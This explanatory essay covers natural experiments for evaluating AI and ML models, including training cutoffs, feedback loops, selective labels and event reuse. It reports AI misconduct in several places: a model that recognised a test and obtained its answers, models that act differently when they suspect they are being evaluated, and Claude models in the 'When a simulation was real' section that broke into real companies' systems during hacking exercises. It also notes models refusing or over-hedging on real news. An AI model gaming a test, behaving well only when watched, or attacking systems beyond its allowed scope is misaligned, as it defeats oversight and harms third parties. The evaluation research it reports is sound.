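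A change that comes from η avoids this problem, but people may not change their habits if they expect it to pass. To test whether a model has learned a lasting relation, researchers need a lasting change in λ whose cause is unrelated to recent outcomes. Court orders can come close to this. In April 2017, a federal judge ordered Harris County, Texas, to release most people charged with misdemeanors within 24 hours of arrest. The case was about people who couldn't afford bail, not a recent rise in missed court dates. But the order also changed which defendants went home, so a risk score would have applied to a different mix of people facing new incentives.

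A state law that takes effect in every county on the same date is safer than a reform that each county chose for itself, provided the legislature wasn't reacting to a statewide rise in missed dates. Randomly assigning reminders rules out this problem completely, but the event is then no longer a natural experiment.

### Models that change what they predict

A model in use can alter the outcomes it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. A bail score, for example, can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. If a high score leads a judge to keep someone in jail, the detention may help cause a later arrest. Koepke and Robinson cite research on Harris County in which pretrial detention raised the share of defendants charged with new felonies within a year by more than 30 percent. If a high score instead leads to reminders and support, the person may come to court and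 make the score look wrong.

Even if the model is frozen, a reform can change outcomes by changing what people do with the score. Suppose 40 percent of high-scoring defendants would miss a court date without support and 20 percent would with it. If judges give support to half of them, 30 percent will miss a date. If a reform extends support to all of them, 20 percent will, although the defendants and the model haven't changed.

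The simplest way to rule this out is to hide the scores from anyone who could act on them, as the Michigan researchers did with their infection model. Calculating the scores afterward from old records also works, unless the decision makers were already using a similar tool. If a score is already in use, a court could withhold it in randomly chosen cases and compare the outcomes.

A trading agent under test can't move prices if it trades with simulated money, and it barely moves them if its orders are tiny compared with the market. But other agents can still influence prices. Wang notes that thousands of user-funded agents already trade. If many of them bought after almost every fall, as the Gemini-based agent did, they could push prices back up. The strategy would then look better in a later back-test partly because similar agents had helped cause the recoveries.

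## Language models and events after their training

A language model learns from text written up to a certain date, its training cutoff. A pandemic or an outage tests a fixed model by abruptly changing the world around it. The cutoff creates a different natural experiment, because the model's exposure to the world stops while the world carries on as before. A model may have memorized the answers to programming problems that appeared before its cutoff, but not to those that appeared afterward. If it does much worse on the later problems, memorization may explain part of its success on the earlier ones.

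### Programming problems on both sides of a cutoff

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, appear to have been the first to use cutoffs this way on a large scale. They tested fixed versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both with a stated cutoff of September 2021, on problems from two sites that had released new ones for over a decade. Codeforces hosts programming competitions, and Project Euler publishes mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code.

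The programmer Horace He had already noticed that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of 10 recent ones. But the recent problems might have been harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. If a model remembers solutions, it should do better on problems that people have copied often, but only if those problems came out before the cutoff. They fitted an equation of the form

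log odds of passing a test case = a + b · difficulty + c · log(GitHub mentions)

with separate values of a, b and c for problems from before and after the cutoff. The table gives the results for Codeforces as odds ratios, exp(b) and exp(c), where 1 means no relation.

| | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub mentions | 1.045 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.014 |
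| Difficulty | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.115 | 0.228 |
| Number of problems | 6,738 | 1,378 | 6,738 | 1,378 |

GPT-4 did better on widely copied problems than on others, but only among problems from before the cutoff. The 95 percent confidence interval for the later odds ratio, 0.986 to 1.014, excludes the earlier estimate of 1.045, so the smaller number of later problems doesn't explain the change. The advantage was modest. If the analysis used natural logarithms, a problem with 100 mentions had about 22 percent higher odds of being solved than a problem with one, enough to raise a pass rate of 20 percent to about 23 percent. The evidence for GPT-3.5 is weaker because the intervals for the two periods overlap heavily.

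On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the 70 or so problems released after the cutoff. But the models had to state each answer directly, without running any code, which is very hard to do except from memory. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of whether they could have written a working program.

Problem difficulty mattered both before and after the training cutoff, which suggests that the models weren't relying on memory alone. When Roberts and colleagues gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title, GitHub mentions made no difference in either period, which fits the memory explanation less well.

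### Tests that researchers keep renewing

Any fixed set of problems eventually predates some newer model's training cutoff, so researchers have to keep adding new problems. Several recent tests draw these from the news.

*RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy at checking claims fell from 70.07 percent on items from before 2024 to 48.74 percent on the most recent ones. This fall isn't evidence that the earlier score was inflated, because checking a claim requires knowledge of the facts, and using facts learned in training is a legitimate way to do it.

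*LiveFact* (2026) supplies evidence with each claim, so a model needs to reason about the evidence instead of remembering the event. Its December 2025 version has 4,222 claims, split almost evenly among real, fake and ambiguous. A typical error was too much caution; in one case, the model called a claim ambiguous even though the official minutes of a meeting contradicted it.

Chatbots that can search the web do much better on new events. In February 2026, researchers asked six commercial chatbots about same-day news, and the best three answered 93.7 to 95.6 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). But such scores depend on both the search engine and how well the model reads the results, so they hardly test what the model learned in training.

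### Why a cutoff is not a clean break

The problems can change around a model's training cutoff. On Codeforces, the median length of the publicly visible test inputs was 18 characters before September 2021 and 38 afterward, and problems with longer inputs are probably harder.

Comparing two models with different training cutoffs can help separate the effect of lost exposure from that of added difficulty. Suppose model A's cutoff is at the start of 2023 and model B's is at the start of 2025. A scores 60 percent on problems from 2022 and 40 percent on problems from 2024, while B scores 65 and 60 percent. B could have seen both sets in training, so its 5-point drop is an estimate of the added difficulty, which leaves 15 points of A's drop for lost exposure. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that added difficulty would lower both scores equally. If B had memorized many of the answers,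 difficulty would hardly affect its score, and the 15-point estimate would be too high.

A model's knowledge can also extend a few months past its stated cutoff date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to help researchers separate training data from test data. Later facts can enter through fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. A model's release date is a safer limit, unless the developer later adds news to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.

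*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates training cutoffs from behavior by asking models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events and looking for dates at which a model's score drops. Most models had one or two such dates. Mixtral-8x22B had three, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had none because it did badly throughout. On questions about events after the drop, Gemma 3-4B refused to answer 13 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99 percent. The drop may therefore partly reflect how developers trained a model to handle uncertainty.

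Even a cutoff that researchers impose themselves can look blurred. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which learned from historical text up to 1913. The researchers measured how unexpected it and similar models found descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, using

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

The figure began to rise around each model's cutoff, in some cases shortly before it, perhaps because people keep writing about an event for years and the latest events had little coverage yet. This measure can't rule out that the training data included some later text, so the researchers also tested whether the models could recall each event. That check works only for a model that can recall earlier events, since a model that recalls nothing would pass automatically.

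An easier method is to ask the model whether it knows about an event. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model about 20 events and kept the 8 that the model reported having no reliable knowledge of. Such reports are doubtful, because *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, found that models acknowledged their cutoffs less than 30 percent of the time on average. Even when an event is new to a model, the model may be able to judge claims about it from general knowledge. In the misinformation study, the model could assess 122 of the 240 false claims this way and had no basis for judging 108.

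The date in the system prompt can also affect accuracy, which matters when replaying an old event. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed this date for several model families, and only Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Llama's standard prompt states a cutoff of December 2023 directly above the current date. With dates in 1941 and 1963, a small Llama model lost about 20 percentage points on two common tests, largely because it refused to answer. Plausible recent dates had no clear effect.

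Web access can defeat the design. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes a report of two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was taking a test, worked out which one, and obtained the answers.

### True news that models rejected

When asked about an event that is missing from its training data, a model can respond that it has no information, look the event up, or deny that it happened. On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 AM Eastern time, WIRED asked four AI services why this had happened. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. The AI critic Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's Gemini did not.

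Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. Columbia Journalism Review argues that OpenAI probably hadn't retrained the model in that time, so ChatGPT probably got the first answer wrong because it was inconsistent about when to search. One question put to four services is only anecdotal evidence. But the wrong answer was a failure of conduct as well as of knowledge, since the model could have said that the event might be too recent for it to know about.

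Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 without internet access, it refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it could go online. In early 2026, however, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes reasoned that real search results were satire or part of a simulated scenario, and considered whether someone was testing it, although it usually still gave a reasonable answer.

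In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026), a model that judged short news videos by their content was too skeptical of unusual events that had really happened. Similar reasoning led to the right answer about another video, though, which claimed that an asteroid had struck the moon, since such an event would have been in the news everywhere. Doubting startling claims is usually sensible, but a model that rejects them all will miss every real shock. If only 2 in 100 startling claims are true, that model will still be right 98 percent of the time.

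A model may still reject a new fact after being trained on it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained models on new facts and then had them reason step by step. Sometimes a model recalled the new fact, labeled it "fictional", and went back to what it had learned earlier. But the new facts were deliberately false (one was that Japan's official language is Swedish), so the experiment doesn't show how a model would treat a surprising fact that was true and appeared in many sources.

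### Evaluation awareness

Gemini's suspicion that it was being tested is an example of evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to tell tests from real use. This ability can make any test of conduct less reliable, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, and people scored 0.92. On tasks in which a model acts over many steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.95. These figures may not describe what models do unprompted, because asking whether something is a test suggests that it might be. A model could also hide the ability by answering badly on purpose.

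Google DeepMind instead checked Gemini's reasoning for suspicion that a scenario was contrived. In one scenario, Gemini manages a clinic's patient records and has to make them 100 percent complete before an audit, but some of the data doesn't exist, so the honest course is to fail the audit. Across three sets of such scenarios, Gemini acted unethically almost as often when it clearly reasoned that the setting was contrived as it did overall.

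Gemini behaved better than usual when it described the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and worse when it described it as a puzzle or a role-play without consequences. DeepMind concludes that a model may misbehave more or less often in real use than in such tests. The study establishes an association, not a cause, and it counted only suspicions that Gemini stated. Other models may differ. DeepMind cites evidence that Claude Opus misbehaves less when it mentions that it may be in a test, and more when researchers suppress this awareness.

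Records of what models did during a real shock are worth studying because they seem to avoid the problem of models detecting that they are being tested. But a researcher who replays an old crisis to a model is running a test, and the model may recognize it as one, just as a trading agent may recognize a crash from its training data.

Even during a live event, a model can mistake reality for a test, because real shocks and tests are both full of unlikely things. DeepMind's researchers say that it is very hard to get models to do anything surprising without some drama in the scenario. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a startling case is a test is

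P(test | startling) = P(startling | test) · P(test) / [P(startling | test) · P(test) + P(startling | real) · P(real)]

Suppose that 10 percent of the cases a model meets are tests, and that half of the tests but only 1 percent of real cases contain something startling. The probability that a startling case is a test is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 percent, and a model that had learned these proportions perfectly would estimate the same. If a shock then made half of all real cases startling, the true probability would fall to 10 percent, but a model trained before the shock would still estimate 85 percent. The argument for using real events is therefore strongest when the change looks ordinary to the model, such as a new form or a revised price list, and weakest for the dramatic shocks that researchers most want to study.

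### When a simulation was real

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which a Claude model broke into real organizations' systems during a hacking exercise with a fictional target. Anthropic had found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The incidents involved seven runs and four models.

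The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described the internet as an elaborate simulation. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run, the copies judged 79 percent of it to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly judged only 1 percent that way. This comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because the fresh copies were asked directly what was real, while the model didn't address the question in 27 percent of the run's steps. The instructions had also given it a reason to expect a simulation. Still, the model could evidently recognize most of the evidence, so a lack of competence is a poor explanation for its behavior.

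The model's stated view of its surroundings also did not explain its actions well. The researchers replayed the run from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model stated that the internet was or might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45 percent. Only an explicit statement that the system was live reliably stopped that plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22 percent of replays. In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It now says that it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

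Claude Opus 4.7 failed for a different reason. It identified its target as a real company but treated the company as within the scope of the exercise. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which the model engaged the company's site from about 69 to 23 percent. An observer who saw only the break-ins could easily have attributed both incidents to the same cause.

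Anthropic suspects that training contributed to the first kind of failure. Many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that concluded "this is a simulation" was usually correct, just as moving right usually worked for the CoinRun agent during training. This didn't become a problem until a test was mistakenly connected to the internet. But Anthropic didn't find a definite cause, and milder forms of the same biased reasoning didn't become more common during training.

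The accidents exposed a gap in Anthropic's pre-release tests, which had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic can't say how often its models would fail in that situation, however, because the accidents have no clean comparison group. The first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did, so dividing the number of incidents by that total wouldn't give a failure rate. The investigators also found the cases by looking for harm, and the incidents involved different models working on different exercises. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that the incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison".

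With so few runs, a reassuring contrast with Mythos 5 can also be due to chance. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognized a real company, but when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time.

Replays are the closest thing to a comparison group because they hold the model and the earlier events constant, but they are simulations, as are the new tests Anthropic built to resemble the accidents. In Anthropic's version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way, and this time it was correct. The lower rates for the newer models are encouraging but may not carry over to a real network. A clean experiment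 would have to connect some runs to real systems at random, which would put the owners of those systems at risk.

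## What can make the inference wrong

In the invented hospital example, an outbreak raised a model's error by an estimated 6 points. Other changes at the same time, gaps in the records, or people's reactions could make that estimate too high, so that the model looks more fragile than it is, or too low, which could hide a failure.

### Other changes at the same moment

Governments and hospitals usually respond to an emergency with several changes. *Using Difference-in-Differences to Identify Causal Effects of COVID-19 Policies* (Goodman-Bacon and Marcus, 2020) gives the example of Madrid, which locked down on March 14, 2020, ten days before Liverpool. Spanish officials had already encouraged social distancing on March 9 and closed schools on March 13. Comparing infections in the two cities would probably overstate the lockdown's effect, because the difference would also include the effects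 of these other measures.

For a model, the estimate can be biased in either direction. If the affected hospitals changed how they recorded data that month, the resulting errors would look as if the virus had caused them. If they brought in senior doctors who wrote better notes, the estimate of the virus's effect on errors would be too low.

The best check is a comparison group that went through everything except the event itself, such as hospitals that reorganized for an outbreak that never reached them. Timing can also help rule out causes. COVID-19 takes a median of about five days to cause symptoms, so a lockdown is unlikely to explain a drop in reported cases the next day. If a lender counts a loan as in default after three missed monthly payments, a jump in defaults a week after a shock must have another cause.

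If the changes can't be separated, the 6 points still measure how much the model's error changed during an outbreak and the hospitals' response to it. A hospital considering the model may want exactly that number, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar patients caused the errors.

### Changes in who appears in the data

If routine patients stay home during an outbreak, a model's error can rise simply because frail patients, who are harder to predict, make up a larger share of those who still come in. If the frail patients stay home instead, its error falls.

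Researchers can correct for a change in the mix of patients by weighting them to match the old mix, but only on traits in the records. The routine patients who still come may be sicker than those who stay away in ways the records don't show, and weighting can't correct for that.

Researchers can also bias the comparison themselves by dropping cases based on what happened after the event. Sekhon and Titiunik (2012), in *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments*, describe a study of American elections that compared incumbents and challengers who had barely won, keeping only the districts where the winner ran again. Even if luck decided the close races, this selection made the two groups less comparable, because about 20 percent of the incumbents retired before the next election and none of the challengers did. The incumbents who remained were probably the stronger ones.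 Studying only the users who stayed with an app after an outage would have the same flaw.

It is safer to define the sample by something fixed before the shock, such as everyone registered with a hospital in February, and to check how many of them later appear in the data. If many are missing for unknown reasons, the result applies only to the people who do appear.

### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

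A bank learns whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in bail decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that detaining someone hides the outcome the risk score was meant to predict. Medicine has a related problem called verification bias, in which only some patients get the test that would settle their diagnosis.

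Suppose that 100 of a hospital's patients have a disease and a model flags 70 of them, both before and after a shock. The hospital tests everyone the model flags, but the shock leaves fewer tests for everyone else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the model flags | 70 | 70 |
| Patients with the disease whom it misses | 30 | 30 |
| Share of unflagged patients tested | 50% | 10% |
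| Missed patients whom the tests find | 15 | 3 |
| Apparent share of cases the model catches | 82% | 96% |

The model seems to improve because the hospital detects fewer of its mistakes. If the hospital had started testing everyone instead, the model would have seemed to get worse, falling from 82 to 70 percent. Testing depends on patients' characteristics, doctors' judgment and available resources, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), and a shock can change all of them.

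The usual correction gives more weight to outcomes that were unlikely to become known. If the hospital tests a tenth of unflagged patients, each of the 3 missed cases it finds stands for 10, which restores the correct figure of 70 percent. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this with an adjustment for a new population:

expected error = average over old cases of [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] · [D / π(x)] · L

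Here L is the model's error on a case, D is 1 if the case's outcome is known and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the probability of knowing the outcome of a case with inputs x. The first ratio gives more weight to kinds of cases that are more common in the new population. In tests on hospital records, the full method, which builds on this formula, tracked the true error better than methods that corrected only one of the two problems.

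The formula depends on two assumptions that no one can test directly. The first is that the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in both populations. The formula therefore can't be used to detect concept shift, in which the shock changes that relation. Researchers who have some outcomes from after the shock can avoid this assumption by correcting only for selection. The second is that, among cases with the same recorded inputs, chance determines whose outcomes become known. If doctors test the unflagged patients who look ill in ways the records don't show, the weighting will count too many missed cases and make the model look worse than it is.

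Testing a small random sample of unflagged patients would solve the problem. Where that is impossible, experts can judge what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, uses such judgments. It scores the model separately on patients whose outcomes are certain and on those whose outcomes the experts had to guess.

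If neither is available, researchers can only determine a range of possible values. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops such ranges for the risk of especially large losses, but an ordinary error rate is a simpler example. Suppose that before a shock, researchers knew the outcomes of 95 percent of cases, and the model was wrong about 10 percent of these. Its error rate over all cases was then between 9.5 and 14.5 percent, depending on the unknown outcomes. If they know only 70 percent of outcomes after the shock, and the model is wrong about 12 percent of these, its error rate is between 8.4 and 38.4 percent. Because the two ranges overlap, the researchers can't be sure that the error rate rose.

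### Operators who step in

Doctors who act on a model's predictions can change how accurate it appears, as judges can when they act on a bail score. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts whether patients will have an unplanned return to the hospital within 30 days. Doctors may schedule follow-up appointments for the patients it rates as high-risk. If the appointments work, some of these patients don't return, so the model's high-risk predictions look less accurate than they were. Its low-risk predictions tend to look too accurate, because the patients left without an appointment are mostly the safest ones.

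A shock can change how often doctors act on a model's warnings. If clinics close and follow-up appointments stop, more high-risk patients will return to the hospital, and the warnings will seem to have become more accurate.

Randomly assigning the appointments would remove this bias. Without randomization, researchers can compare the model's predictions with outcomes among patients with similar records who got the same treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that this can work if doctors' choices are as good as random among similar patients, or if the bias in those choices stays constant over time. The second condition is doubtful in an emergency, when doctors may suddenly trust a model much more or much less.

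Operators can also retrain, override or switch off a model just as it starts to fail, which usually hides part of the failure. Suppose a model's error is 5, 10 and 20 percent in three successive hours and would have been 40 percent in the fourth, but the company switches it off after the third. The recorded average is 11.7 percent instead of 18.8. Waymo's suspension of rides during the San Francisco blackout similarly cut the record short. If operators retrain or override the model instead, the record continues, but it reflects a different model or the combined performance of the model and the person correcting it.

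To see what operators changed, researchers need a log with the time of every intervention. They can also run a frozen copy of the model in the background on the same inputs, without using its answers. This works well for a model that forecasts electricity demand, but not for a driverless car that operators have parked, because the copy then has no traffic to respond to. Without a copy, researchers can report how bad the failure was before operators stepped in. If the error was still rising at that point, they can add that the failure would probably have been worse without the intervention.

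### Early reactions and spillovers

People may react before the official date of an event. In Madrid and Liverpool, they made more trips to shops just before the lockdowns to stock up. If this spread the virus, the extra infections before the lockdown would make the later drop look too large. People had also started to avoid public transport days earlier, and in a simple comparison the effect of that caution would look like an effect of the lockdown.

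Suppose applicants rush to claim a benefit before the rules tighten, and many of them fill in the forms badly. The model's error will be unusually high just before the change, so the estimated rise in error will be too small. An event study can reveal this as a bump in the last weeks before the change. Researchers can then leave those weeks out and use an earlier baseline. If the early reactions built up too gradually for that, researchers may still be able to tell whether they make the estimate too high or too low.

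Interference is a similar problem across places instead of time. It occurs when a shock in one place also affects the place used for comparison. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus note that 3,000 football fans traveled from Spain to Liverpool on March 11, 2020, and that a match between Madrid and Manchester teams six days later was called off. Madrid's lockdown may therefore have reduced infections in England too, which would make the lockdown's effect look smaller than it was if the two places were compared. A blackout likewise affects cars outside it when the same remote assistants serve cars in both areas.

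Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect. If an overwhelmed hospital sends its routine patients to an unaffected neighbor, its own cases become harder on average and the neighbor's become easier, which widens the gap between the model's error rates at the two hospitals.

Researchers can check for spillovers by repeating the comparison with more distant hospitals. For randomized trials, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing units that match how people influence one another, for example by assigning whole teams instead of individuals. With a shock, researchers would compare whole regions instead of hospitals, which removes spillovers within a region but leaves far fewer units to compare.

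### Thousands of records from one event

Cars in the same blackout share the weather, the traffic and the remote staff, so they tend to do well or badly together. Each additional car therefore adds less information than an independent one would. If m units each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(1/m²) · [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

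The last bracket is the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the variance. Dividing m by it therefore gives the number of independent units that would be equally informative.

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area. No one has published the correlation between them, but even a correlation of 0.05 would give a design effect of 1 + 828 × 0.05 = 42.4 and reduce the effective sample to 829 / 42.4, or about 20 cars.

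If 30 percent of the cars had gotten stuck, treating them as independent would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 27 to 33 percent. With an effective sample of 20, the interval is about 10 to 50 percent. A larger fleet would hardly help, because the effective sample cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. For the same fleet, the effective sample would be 89 cars with a correlation of 0.01 and 5 with a correlation of 0.2.

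Data from a single blackout can't show which of these correlations is right. A shared influence makes all the cars do better or worse than they would in another blackout, and the data include no other blackout for comparison. The 829 results could look exactly the same whether ρ was 0 or 0.2. The effective sample of 20 therefore depends on an assumption about how much blackouts differ.

These problems don't matter to a researcher who only wants to know how many cars got stuck that night, since counting them is enough. But a claim about blackouts in general has a sample size of one, because the data come from a single blackout.

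Standard methods can fail badly with so few events. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated a treatment with no effect, comparing a few treated units with 100 untreated ones. They used a common test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time.

| Treated units | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84 |
| 2 | 35 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 |

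The test compares treated units with one another to estimate how much they vary. With only one treated unit, it has nothing to compare, so it sets this variation to zero and makes the result look far more certain than it is.

Other methods take the missing information from untreated units or quiet periods, as placebo tests for synthetic controls do. They work only if the treated unit varies about as much as the untreated ones, or as much as it did in quiet periods. That is questionable for shocks, because one blackout may differ from another much more than one ordinary evening differs from another.

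### Shocks chosen after the result is known

Researchers often hear about a shock because a model failed during it. Stranded robotaxis make the news and a surge of sepsis alerts prompts a study, but a power cut that the cars handle well does neither. Studies that begin with a known failure will therefore overstate how often models fail, and usually how large the failures are.

Chance alone can make a model appear to fail badly. Suppose a model experiences 40 minor shocks, none of which affects it, and its measured error changes randomly each time with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest rise will average about 4.3 points. A researcher who studies only that event will probably find a statistically significant effect. The probability that at least one of the 40 changes is significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent.

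The remedy is to use a source unrelated to the model, such as a utility's record of power cuts, to list every event of that kind, and then score the model on all of them. If the data from events that drew little attention no longer exist, the study can still show that a failure occurred, but not how common such failures are.

Even researchers who choose an event fairly can find false effects if many of them use the same event. In *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2022), Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues simulated this with real data on American companies. They invented a law that took effect in different states in different years, made it affect 10 of 293 variables, and tested all 293. The tests found the 10 real effects and about 25 false ones.

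They then examined two events that finance researchers have used repeatedly. One was a set of state laws that restrict hostile takeovers. Earlier studies had reported significant effects on 73 of the 114 outcomes they tested, but only 28 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The other was Regulation SHO, an experiment in which American regulators lifted a restriction on short selling, or betting that a stock will fall, for about a third of the stocks in a large index. Earlier studies had reported significant effects on 219 of 434 outcomes, and only about a tenth remained significant after the correction.

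Randomization doesn't prevent this problem. Regulators chose the stocks for Regulation SHO in a way that resembles a lottery, yet *The Road to False Positives* (2024) gives another reason to doubt many of the results. Early studies found that lifting the restriction didn't affect the amount of short selling outstanding or stock returns, but more than 80 later studies reported indirect effects on companies. A close re-examination supported the suspicion that many of those reported effects were false.

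Many studies could easily end up testing models on the first wave of COVID-19, just as many have reused Regulation SHO. If ten teams each tested three models on four measures, and the pandemic had affected none of them, about 6 of the 120 results would still be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. Heath and colleagues suggest requiring a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of at least 2.5 after 5 earlier findings from an event and 3.0 after 20, instead of the usual 1.96. The guidelines for AI trials recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.8. Researchers can address the problem by testing on a new event, but not by collecting more records from the same one.

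Reusing an event also weakens the causal argument, because each successful study identifies something else the event changed. The study of cancer patients in Pennsylvania found that they had fewer laboratory tests during the pandemic. Anyone who now attributes another model's decline in 2020 to unfamiliar patients has to explain why missing tests weren't responsible.

### Registration in advance

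Researchers can prevent much of this by registering the models, the measures and the events before they know the results. The events are the unusual part. A plan can't name a blackout that hasn't happened, but it can define a trigger, for example:

- **Trigger:** a power cut affecting at least 50,000 customers for two hours in a city where the cars operate, according to the utility
- **Model:** the software version in use that morning
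- **Measure:** requests for help per dark signal, hour by hour
- **Comparison:** cars elsewhere in the city, and the same hours in the previous four weeks
- **Publication:** every event that meets the trigger, whatever the result

Researchers shouldn't use the model's own score to choose which events to study, because they would then select the days when the model did badly. Including events where nothing went wrong lets them calculate a failure rate.

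Even when the event is fixed, the analyst has a lot of freedom in how to analyze it. In *Researchers' Degrees-of-Flexibility and the Credibility of Difference-in-Differences Estimates*, Weill, Stigler and colleagues (2021) re-examined research on how pandemic policies affected social distancing and found that estimates from a standard method were not robust to minor changes in the analysis. Craig and colleagues recommend making the protocol public before the analysis begins and recording every later amendment. Readers can then tell which analyses the researchers planned and which they thought of after seeing the data.

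Registration has limits, though. Few people in 2019 would have written a trigger that fitted COVID-19 well, although "a national health emergency" might have worked. Someone also has to store old versions of the model and their inputs for years without knowing if the trigger will ever occur. Registering a study of a famous past event isn't fully convincing, because researchers already know roughly what happened. A registered study can also still have any of the other biases in this section.

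### When "as if random" is not enough

Sekhon and Titiunik argue that even when an event strikes as if at random, the groups that chance makes comparable may not be the ones the researcher wants to compare. If they are right, as-if randomness isn't enough to justify a natural experiment, though researchers often defend one that way.

Suppose hospital A loses power and moves a randomly chosen half of its patients to hospital B, which uses a risk model. The model does worse on the new arrivals than on B's own patients. This isn't a fair test of how the model handles unfamiliar patients, even though both groups now have the same doctors and equipment, because random selection made the transferred patients comparable only to those who stayed at A. B's own patients may be younger or have longer records at B. Comparing the two halves of A's patients is valid, but they are now in different hospitals,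 so the result mixes the effect of the model's setting with everything else that differs between A and B.

Sekhon and Titiunik found the same difficulty in research on redistricting, which moves voters from one politician's district to another's. They recommend asking which groups would be comparable if the event had been random, and then whether comparing those groups answers the original question. Both answers depend on the details of the event, so calling it "as if random" isn't enough to justify a particular comparison.

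A second shock can also make the effect of the first harder to estimate. In India, a lottery reserved some local council seats for women in 1997, and another lottery reserved seats in 2002. A study of the lasting effects of the first lottery excluded every seat that the second had reserved. Among the remaining seats, women won 22 percent of those reserved in 1997 and 4 percent of the others. With all seats included, the figures were 47 and 34 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Neither excluding nor including those seats is automatically right, because the effect of the first reservation may depend on whether there was a second. Researchers studying a first pandemic wave must likewise decide whether to include hospitals that a second wave also hit.

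### When a biased estimate is enough

A biased estimate can still refute a claim that a model is robust if the bias makes the failure look smaller than it was. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus advise researchers who can't remove a bias to work out its direction. Britain's advice on social distancing probably reduced infections in Liverpool, so comparing Madrid with Liverpool would make Madrid's lockdown look less effective than it was. If the comparison still shows that the lockdown reduced infections, this bias is no reason to doubt that it did. Similarly, if operators switched off a model at its worst moment and the remaining record still shows a large failure, the missing hours are no reason to doubt that the model failed.

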